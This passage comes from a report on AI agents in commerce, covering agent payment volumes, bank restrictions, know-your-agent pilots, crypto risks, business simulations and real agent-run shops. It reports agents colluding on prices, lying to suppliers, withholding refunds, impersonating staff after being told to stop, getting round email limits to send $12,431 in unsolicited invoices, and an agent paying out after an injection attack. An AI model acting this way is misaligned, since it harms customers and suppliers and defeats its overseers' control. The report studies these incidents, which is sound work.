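| The agent buys the wrong thing within its limit | The buyer may have to rely on the shop's returns policy | The buyer loses the money unless the seller returns it |
| The seller does not deliver | The buyer can ask for a chargeback | The buyer loses the money unless the seller returns it |
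| A criminal tricks the agent into paying | The bank may recover the money, but liability is unsettled | The buyer probably loses the money, though the issuer may freeze it |

### How much of the traffic is real trade

Outsiders can measure x402 payments because they appear on public blockchains, whereas card records are private. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. They were worth only about $52.7 million in total, an average of roughly 26 cents each, and much of that was not trade.

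*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It covers 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, over 280 days ending in June 2026. Many of the usual signs of fake trading don't work here, because genuine agents also make rapid, identical, tiny payments. So Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went next, to see whether it ever reached someone outside the group of wallets that sent it.

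The researchers classed 21.2 percent of the payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of one another in November 2025. Another 63.8 percent of the payments were between linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the wallet that had funded the 337 wallets. The remaining 15 percent of payments went to recipients with no detectable link to the payer.

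Linked wallets do not prove deception, since a company that manages wallets for many customers might fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine trade, from $188,000 to $20.3 million. The upper figure includes every payment that was not provably fictitious. The lower one includes only payments to an advertised service from a payer with no detected link to it, though some of these could still be between connected parties whose links the method missed.

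Inflating the number of payments costs very little. Facilitators pay the network fees, and Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees. The supply of services to buy is also smaller than it looks. A catalogue run by Coinbase listed 25,163 paid services on Base, but they led to only 811 different payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

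Any simple script can use x402, so a real payment may not come from an AI agent. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers, which left $25.6 million in payments. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period, looked like the work of agents. The test treated varied prices as a sign of an agent, so it may have missed agents that repeatedly buy one thing from one service. Hodge estimates that agents recently spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

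Visa and Artemis estimate that x402 had handled $15.0 million by April 2026, excluding fake and test payments. That is within Ling and colleagues' range for genuine trade, though it covers more blockchains. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply an average of about 14 cents, so the description may fit only the typical payment. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed* reports that Artemis's filter classed an average of 64 percent of payments as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026. Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* reports that the share had fallen from about 90 percent in the early days to between 20 and 30 percent. Artemis keeps its method secret so that cheats can't work around it, so no one can check it against the much higher figures from Ling and colleagues.

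x402 shows that software can pay for services this way, but it doesn't yet show that many agents do. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that agents could direct as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. The small x402 figures give this forecast very little support, but they don't refute it, because most of that spending would presumably be ordinary shopping, which suits cards better.

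### Why banks disagreed in autumn 2026

An agent can also skip the special protocols and log in to its user's bank account. In October 2026 several large American firms said that they would not let outside agents move money this way. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the policies of three banks:

- **Citi** does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions. Customers can still give some approved services permission to read their account information.
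- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account.
- **JPMorgan Chase** warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, and is keeping outside agents away while it builds its own tools to protect customers.

The brokerage Charles Schwab took the same position and was blocking Meta's assistant Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

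The banks have reason to worry about liability, because a bank that receives the right password cannot easily tell whether it came from the customer, an honest agent or a manipulated one. If the money disappears, the customer will probably ask the bank to replace it. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that speakers at an industry conference had already warned in June that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, and some officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

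Banks could also lose a great deal of money if agents automatically move customers' deposits to accounts that pay more interest. The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent, while accounts elsewhere pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. Someone with $10,000 in a checking account could earn at least $320 more a year by moving it, but many people never get around to it. Muse's launch in September 2026 made this risk to banks more pressing.

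JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimated that paying 3 percent on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Banks use these deposits to fund loans, so the economist argued that widespread use of agents that get customers better rates could affect the wider financial system. But from a customer's point of view, the banks are blocking a tool that would get customers a better rate.

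Both motives probably matter. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own service to move idle cash and Schwab is introducing its own assistant, so the restrictions are not a rejection of automation itself. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. If it still blocked transfers to accounts that pay more interest once those rules existed, liability would seem a weaker explanation.

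Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, took the opposite approach in September, when it introduced a business account that an agent can use to move money. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity, and the business can step in. Ant also promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Because the contract covers these losses, the customer doesn't need a court to decide whether the model's developer or the business was at fault. Ant takes on the risk to attract merchants. Its accounts are for businesses, so it isn't risking a large stock of cheap household deposits, as the American banks would be.

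An agent with one of Coinbase's wallets for agents doesn't need a bank. Even JPMorgan has tested letting a corporate client's agent request transactions in an account. The disagreement over agents' access to accounts is therefore partly about which agents to admit. A bank can learn much more about an agent that a company has registered and given a signed mandate than about one that logs in with a consumer's password.

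### Know your agent

"Know your agent" checks are meant to supply this information. A payment company might check a signature that identifies the agent, a record linking the agent to a verified person or firm, and a mandate that covers the transaction. The person or firm behind the agent still has to pass the KYC check.

Fraud checks on payments, like account monitoring, can wrongly flag an agent's legitimate activity as fraud, for example when it pays at 3 a.m. from a cloud server. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that try to identify legitimate agent payments.

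Visa is running a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, two companies whose software handles business invoices, to test whether companies on different platforms can recognise the same agent. When a buyer's agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent. BILL then completes the payment. The agent does not choose the supplier or negotiate the price.

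Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit, ran the other with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euro balance in an account in Frankfurt and could ask to exchange currency when the balance needed it. Kinexys's agent checked that agent's identity and authority, compared each request with a mandate Hyundai Card had signed, and could then carry out the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it. The first phase used one agent on each side, and later phases are due to test one agent dealing with many.

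In August 2026, Hong Kong began testing how financial institutions might identify the agents that act for their customers in payment workflows, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). Like the other pilots, this one is about recognizing the agent. In September, Ant, Visa and Mastercard started working on a common framework through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. Without a common framework, an agent might need to register separately with every card network, digital wallet and marketplace.

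An identity check confirms an agent's signature and owner, but not that its payments are safe. An honest agent that decides to pay a criminal after reading a malicious web page would still pass. The mandate may catch the payment if the recipient or amount is unusual, but not if the payment falls within the agreed limits. The owner can also replace the model behind the same credentials, so a bank may be dealing with a very different agent from the one it approved months earlier.

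Checks are even weaker on public blockchains. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where people can list agents and their owners. According to Hodge, registration is voluntary, most participants have not registered, and nobody verifies the claims of ownership. Most payments are too small to trigger controls based on value but numerous enough to trigger controls based on volume. A monitoring system designed for people could therefore miss a harmful agent while raising many false alarms about useful ones.

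### The dispute over crypto wallets

Bill Marino and Ari Juels argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that crypto wallets make agents dangerous in new ways. A bank can stop a payment, freeze an account and tell investigators who owns it, whereas blockchains generally let people pay without a bank, record transfers permanently and identify users only by an address. Blockchains also support smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met.

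Marino and Juels think that these features lead to three kinds of harm when an agent makes mistakes, pursues the wrong goal or works for a criminal. Its harmful activity may be hard to stop or undo. Investigators may be unable to connect the activity to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible. A smart contract can also guarantee payment, so the agent can recruit suppliers or accomplices who would not otherwise trust it.

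In one hypothetical case, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the police find the agent and switch it off, the contract may stay on the blockchain and keep taking money from victims.

Real incidents so far have been simpler. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after the attacker inserted commands into its instructions. A bank might have questioned or recalled either payment. But a low spending limit in the wallet would also have prevented most of the loss, so these cases are better evidence for limits than for keeping agents away from cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels propose spending limits, along with wallets that need a human's signature for certain payments and emergency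 switches for smart contracts.

They also acknowledge several exceptions to their account of blockchains. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify customers. Public records can help investigators trace payments, and the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze tokens. The power to freeze tokens is important for x402 because 99.6 percent of the value in Hodge's data was in a single stablecoin, USDC. Its issuer, Circle, could freeze the tokens in an agent's wallet much as a bank freezes an account, if somebody identified the wallet before the money moved on.

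Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, dispute a related but stronger claim, that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. They distinguish an agent's ability to make decisions from its ability to keep running when people try to stop it, and argue that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets the agent make payments automatically, but banks and card companies can allow that too. The agent still runs on somebody's servers, and whoever controls them can switch it off, however much money its wallet contains.

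This is a good answer to some of the marketing for agent wallets, but only a partial answer to Marino and Juels. It was probably never meant to be a complete one, since Juels also co-edited the survey. Switching off a server does not recover money already sent or remove a smart contract that the agent has published. A payment can become final in about a second, long before most operators would notice a problem.

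The reply also holds only if somebody can find the servers and has authority over them. That is usually easy when the operator is a known company, but harder when the operator is anonymous, abroad or profiting from the agent. Some developers are deliberately making it harder by running agents across decentralised networks, where many independent parties supply the computers. Allen and colleagues therefore treat agents that nobody can shut down as a serious future risk. However, they cite tests in which models could not yet copy themselves to outside servers without help, partly because of identity checks.

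Legal responsibility for an agent's payments is also unsettled. Under US guidance from 2013, businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for others have the duties of a money transmitter, but people who use it for themselves do not. Regulators have therefore concentrated on the points where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. An agent that spends its stablecoins directly may never make that exchange. A person who deployed the agent and still instructs it is an obvious candidate for liability, but Allen and colleagues find it unclear whom regulators could pursue if nobody directs its payments any longer.

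## Running a simulated shop

Testing whether an agent can buy stock and sell it at a profit takes months in a real shop, and mistakes cost money, so researchers often simulate the shop. In the best-known simulation, Vending-Bench, from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine.

### A year with a vending machine

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has 365 simulated days to make as much money as it can. It owes a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

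The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, then bargains with them and orders by email. The goods arrive at a storage space, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash. Only the final bank balance counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

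Andon Labs made this version harder than the first, drawing on its experience with real machines such as the shop Claude ran in Anthropic's Project Vend. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after the agent agrees. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The table gives the highest average balances as of late September 2026. It combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which added three models. Each average covers five or six runs.

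| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

Small differences in balance mean little, since the margin of error on Opus 5's balance alone is about $2,100. But the record has clearly risen. According to Radio Royal, the record in February 2026 was $8,017, which Claude Opus 4.6 had just set, well ahead of Gemini 3's $5,478. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the successive record-holders, which rises by $822 a month. The best Chinese models trail by about 111 days.

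Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter of that. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach that estimate, though progress may not be steady.

These balances don't include model inference fees, which come to $810 per simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting the fees shrinks Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380. All three would still make a good profit. Grok 4.3, an older model, ended with an average of $35, so it lost most of its $500 even before fees.

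### What separates a strong run from a weak one

Early agents often lost track of what they were doing. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs of the original test, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. The paper found no clear link between these failures and the point when the model reached the limit on how much text it can consider at once, so limited memory may not explain them.

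The leading models in the second version use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also get lower prices by bargaining persistently or finding cheaper suppliers. Suppose a soda sells for $2.50. An agent that buys it for $1.35 makes $1.15, while one that buys it for $1.00 makes $1.50, or 30 percent more on the same sales.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade from Sakana AI and KPMG, gave a similar result. Each of eight models ran one roasting company for 90 simulated days, while one fixed model ran the five other firms. The leading models charged higher prices than the rest, and the winner, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also paid far less for its inputs.

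Managing stock mostly means timing orders well. An empty slot in the machine earns nothing, but too large an order ties up cash, and a late delivery or failed supplier can disrupt a sensible plan. An agent therefore needs a backup supplier and should run down its stock before the year ends.

The agent also has to withstand suppliers who try to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and a post collected by Backlist suggests this is because Opus 4.8 is weak against adversarial agents, a failing listed in Anthropic's documentation.

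### Price-fixing, lies and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. Competition reduces profits. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena. Agents can avoid a price war by agreeing not to undercut each other, which is a crime for competing companies in the United States.

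In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its rivals to propose charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Inc. Futurism reported that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation.

Such agreements are hard to keep. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a July game in which every agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, which made its machine the cheapest on the site and reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others.

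Agents also lie to suppliers, even when the agents have no competitors. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for sodas, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

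GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Customers also lost money. Claude Opus 4.6 sold someone an out-of-date Snickers, agreed to a refund and then decided not to send it. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and noted that it had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 have also refused refunds.

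### How far the instruction explains this

Andon Labs tells the agents that it will judge them solely on their final balance. News reports of the Opus 4.6 test quoted a blunter instruction, to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. In the Arena, the instructions for Claude Mythos Preview also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to a summary of Anthropic's documentation titled *Andon Labs* (2026). Such a goal does not reward honesty, and a model might reasonably see the exercise as a game that allows bluffing, like poker.

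But models with the same goal behave very differently. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 suggested or joined a price cartel in all six Arena games it played. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations the company ran, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination. The instruction makes cheating tempting, but a model's response probably depends a good deal on its training.

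It is less clear whether honesty costs an agent money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception, fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models, and a lower score. A single invented price quote can win a discount. But GPT-6 Astra, which holds the record, never lied, and it made $6,000 more than Opus 5.5, which lied repeatedly.

A more direct test would give one model several versions of the instruction, including some that require it to keep its promises and obey competition law. If the misconduct disappeared, a business owner could prevent much of it by adding a sentence or two to the instruction. If it persisted, the owner would need controls outside the model, such as a person who approves refunds and supplier contracts.

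### Permits, tariffs and fines

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that an AI agent runs, selling to businesses in several countries and dealing with customs. Most of the team work at Alibaba, and they took the products, suppliers and prices from real Alibaba.com listings. The agent starts with $80,000 and competes against 60 scripted shops for 30 simulated days, which include a full year's festivals and seasons.

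To set a price, the agent has to work out the landed cost, which is the full cost of getting a product to the buyer:

landed cost = supplier's price + freight + tariff + compliance + selling costs

Freight and tariffs vary by country, so a price that is profitable in Brazil can lose money in the United States. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country and filled 98 of 142 orders at less than their landed cost.

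Some products also need a permit before the agent can sell them in a particular country. The agent has to find out which ones, pay a fee and wait for approval. Each sale without a permit brings a fine, which for the k-th such sale is

F(k) = max($500, 15% of the order's value) × min(k, 5)

On small orders, the fines rise from $500 for the first illegal sale to $2,500 for the fifth and every later one. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received an explicit warning and wrote in its reasoning that it had to fix the missing certificate, but it never applied for one. It made 34 illegal sales and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as it had started with.

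The final score is cash plus 85 percent of the cost of unsold stock, minus debts. Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times. The table gives averages for seven of the models.

| Model | Final net worth | Runs ending with at least $80,000 | Stock sold | Margin on orders | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 of 10 | 66% | 52% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 of 10 | 94% | 39% | under $100 |
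| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 of 10 | 76% | 49% | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 of 10 | 72% | 33% | $6,200 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | 1 of 10 | 73% | 17% | $18,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 of 10 | 62% | 30% | $39,600 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 of 10 | 39% | 12% | $51,800 |

The best model finished with nine times as much money as the worst, and 51 percent of all runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol got similar results, Gemini by protecting its profit margins and GPT by selling almost everything it bought. Both kept reinvesting their money, whereas Qwen 3.7 Max left most of its capital unused. Opus 4.8 turned 84 percent of the customer enquiries it answered into sales, the highest rate of any model, but still lost money in six runs out of ten.

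Some agents could recover from bad decisions. By day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off the slow-selling products, paused its advertising and reset its prices, and the business kept going.

Pan and colleagues programmed a strategy by hand that reached $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. It kept reinvesting the proceeds and bought 52 different products, compared with seven or eight for the two leading models. The program used only information available to the agents. But Pan and colleagues had built the simulation and presumably knew what it rewards, so the gap may overstate how far the models fall short of a good merchant new to the market.

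### What a simulated shop leaves out

Simulation lets researchers watch an agent plan over a simulated year without waiting a real one. Every model faces the same market, and researchers can repeat a run to see how much luck matters. In Business Arena, they can also save a run halfway and try a different decision from the same point.

A high score may not carry over even to another simulation. GLM-5.2 came sixth on the September leaderboard of Vending-Bench 2 but lost money in nine of its ten runs in Business Arena. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Business Arena, was not in the top ten on that Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. Pan and colleagues also used a single simulated market for all their main results, so the ranking might be different in another market.

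Neither simulation tests whether an agent can overcome the obstacles to opening an account. Vending-Bench gives the agent an email address, a storage space and a bank account from the start. Getting permits in Business Arena takes planning, but agents don't have to show a passport or appear on live video. They also change prices and answer customers through purpose-built tools, so they never have to find the right button on a real website.

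The agents may also realise that the shop is simulated. Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 worked this out, and Retail Systems reported that the models in the July game did too. A model that thinks its suppliers are imaginary may lie to them more readily than it would to real people, or it may suspect that researchers are watching and behave better than usual. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly cautioned that the results do not prove the model would act the same way in a live business.

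Demand is probably the hardest thing to simulate. The vending machine already has a location and passers-by who want drinks, and Business Arena supplies buyers who are looking for goods. A new business has to find people who want what it sells. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money, none of the first ventures listed had made more than four sales, and all were losing money.

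## Selling to real customers

The first AI agent to run a well-documented real shop sold to people who worked in the same building. Later agents had to attract strangers. Most had something to sell but found hardly any buyers, and few took in any money.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

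Staff from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The customers and their money were real, but the staff also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach the outside world.

The shop lost money, largely because the agent quoted prices without checking its costs and gave in to people who wanted discounts. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. The agent bought a lot of them and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days.

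The agent also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

The second phase went much better, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that December. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop with better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York and London.

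Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Anthropic added it, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same tendency to please. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling, which probably helped profits regardless of what the agents did.

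Both agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

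Project Vend is decent evidence that an agent can keep a small shop running if a person checks its purchases and the customers are mostly honest and come to the shop on their own. It is poor evidence about whether an agent can attract customers, because the shop's customers walked past it every day, told the agent on Slack what they wanted, and had a professional interest in how it did.

### A street shop, a café and two charity drives

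Andon Labs later opened businesses for the general public, including a San Francisco retail shop run by an agent called Luna. The news site SFGATE described a visit in September 2026, which Slashdot summarized as no customers, nothing useful on sale and money disappearing fast. Any shop can be empty when a reporter visits, so that observation is weak evidence, but the losses are consistent with a lack of customers.

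Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* covers the first two weeks of trading. Mona read the lease and listed the tasks to be done, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, turned down applicants with too little specialty coffee experience, and hired two baristas, whom it managed over Slack. Andon Labs was their legal employer, so their livelihoods did not depend on the agent's judgment alone.

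The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in fourteen days. Rent, wages and ingredients have to come out of that revenue, so "boomed" is a generous description. The café also made some unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. These two payments make up 27 percent of the total, if the total includes both. Mona deserves some credit for negotiating them, but an AI-run café is a curiosity, and an ordinary new café might not get such offers.

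Mona missed the main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on a day off. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, in which the staff expected the eggs to explode. More seriously, it wrote to the city's alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human sooner. After being told to stop, it did so again in another colleague's name.

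In December 2026, Andon Labs still listed both the café and the San Francisco shop among its real-world projects. This doesn't show that the café is profitable, because the company describes it as an experiment rather than a commercial venture.

In spring 2025, agents in the AI Village, AI Digest's public experiment, raised about $2,000 for charity by asking strangers for money without selling them anything. Stronger models tried again in 2026 and raised less (Tekofsky, *More capable AI, less money raised*). By then the public could no longer message the agents to help them, so the comparison doesn't show that better models are worse fundraisers. But greater ability alone did not bring in donors, just as it did not bring in customers when agents tried to sell things.

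### Seven models with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs, which publishes experiments with autonomous businesses, gave its agents more freedom and much less help. In the first test, GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours to expand GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already in Apple's app store. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent received an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a $100 virtual card.

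The agent made several sensible changes to the app's code and then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products. Login errors kept it from placing ads with Apple and Meta. It then emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and the founder agreed to let it promote the app on the group's forum. A bot check blocked the agent from posting there, so the founder posted the message at its request.

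As the deadline approached, the agent paid a user-testing service $99.50 for 50 testers to get more users. It set up the campaign to give them an incentive to pay for the app, which meant spending the business's money to make the business's sales look better. It also sent many emails to people already testing the app. In the last 12 hours, it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and there was no new revenue.

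The setup caused some of these problems. The agent created a virtual card but could not get its security code, because that part of the bank's service was broken. The Mac also ran out of memory and froze for three hours, though a more alert agent might have noticed that its web browser was using all the memory.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a test of seven models. Each had 72 hours, $300 in a bank account, a Mac mini, an email address, a Stripe account for taking payments and browsing tools meant to get past CAPTCHAs. Because humans provided the accounts, the agents could skip many of the usual sign-up barriers. Their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

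No customer paid the agents anything. Their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid to itself. The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, and inference cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800 more. They sent 2,797 emails, but only 11 genuine visitors came, and their paid ads appeared only 76 times in total.

Grok 4.5 set up a service that rewrote job applicants' résumés. Instead of marketing it, Grok collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News threads where people had posted that they were looking for work, and emailed them repeatedly. Some recipients asked it to stop. One started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting the emails, which were arriving about three times a day.

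Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to audit code on GitHub. It emailed free reports to the code's owners to promote a more thorough paid audit. When it reached its email account's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service temporarily blocked it. It then found that Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and that the agent's sending limits did not apply to those emails.

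So it sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had not ordered anything. The model considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was a legitimate way to follow up a free audit. Grok found the same way around its email limit and sent another $81 in invoices, for a combined total of $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents once it learned what they were doing, and cancelled all the invoices.

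Email providers limit sending partly to prevent spam, and both models treated the limit as a technical fault to work around. An invoice is worse than an advertisement because a busy recipient may pay it by mistake. If one person had paid an average Qwen invoice, about $247, Qwen would have had more revenue than the other six models combined and scored higher on a test that counts only money.

Almost all the other agents put themselves to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol, which offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies.

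### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) on December 5, 2026, testing newer models with more money and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each came up with five business ideas and received $1,000 to start each one. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had an American bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent in charge could start other agents to help. It had to offer something customers could not get by asking a chatbot, deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy. Andon Labs banned human help and cold outreach (contacting people who have not asked to hear from the business).

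| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The loss figures come from Andon Labs' results for the individual businesses, and the revenue figures come from Faisal. None of the figures include inference costs, so the real losses were larger.

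Fable made most of its money from useful but mundane documents. It sold four reports that builders need to show that a design meets energy rules, for $316 in total, and two sets of same-day funeral programmes, for $338. Its other five sales, four from a business called Santa Picked Up and one translation, brought in about $44 in total.

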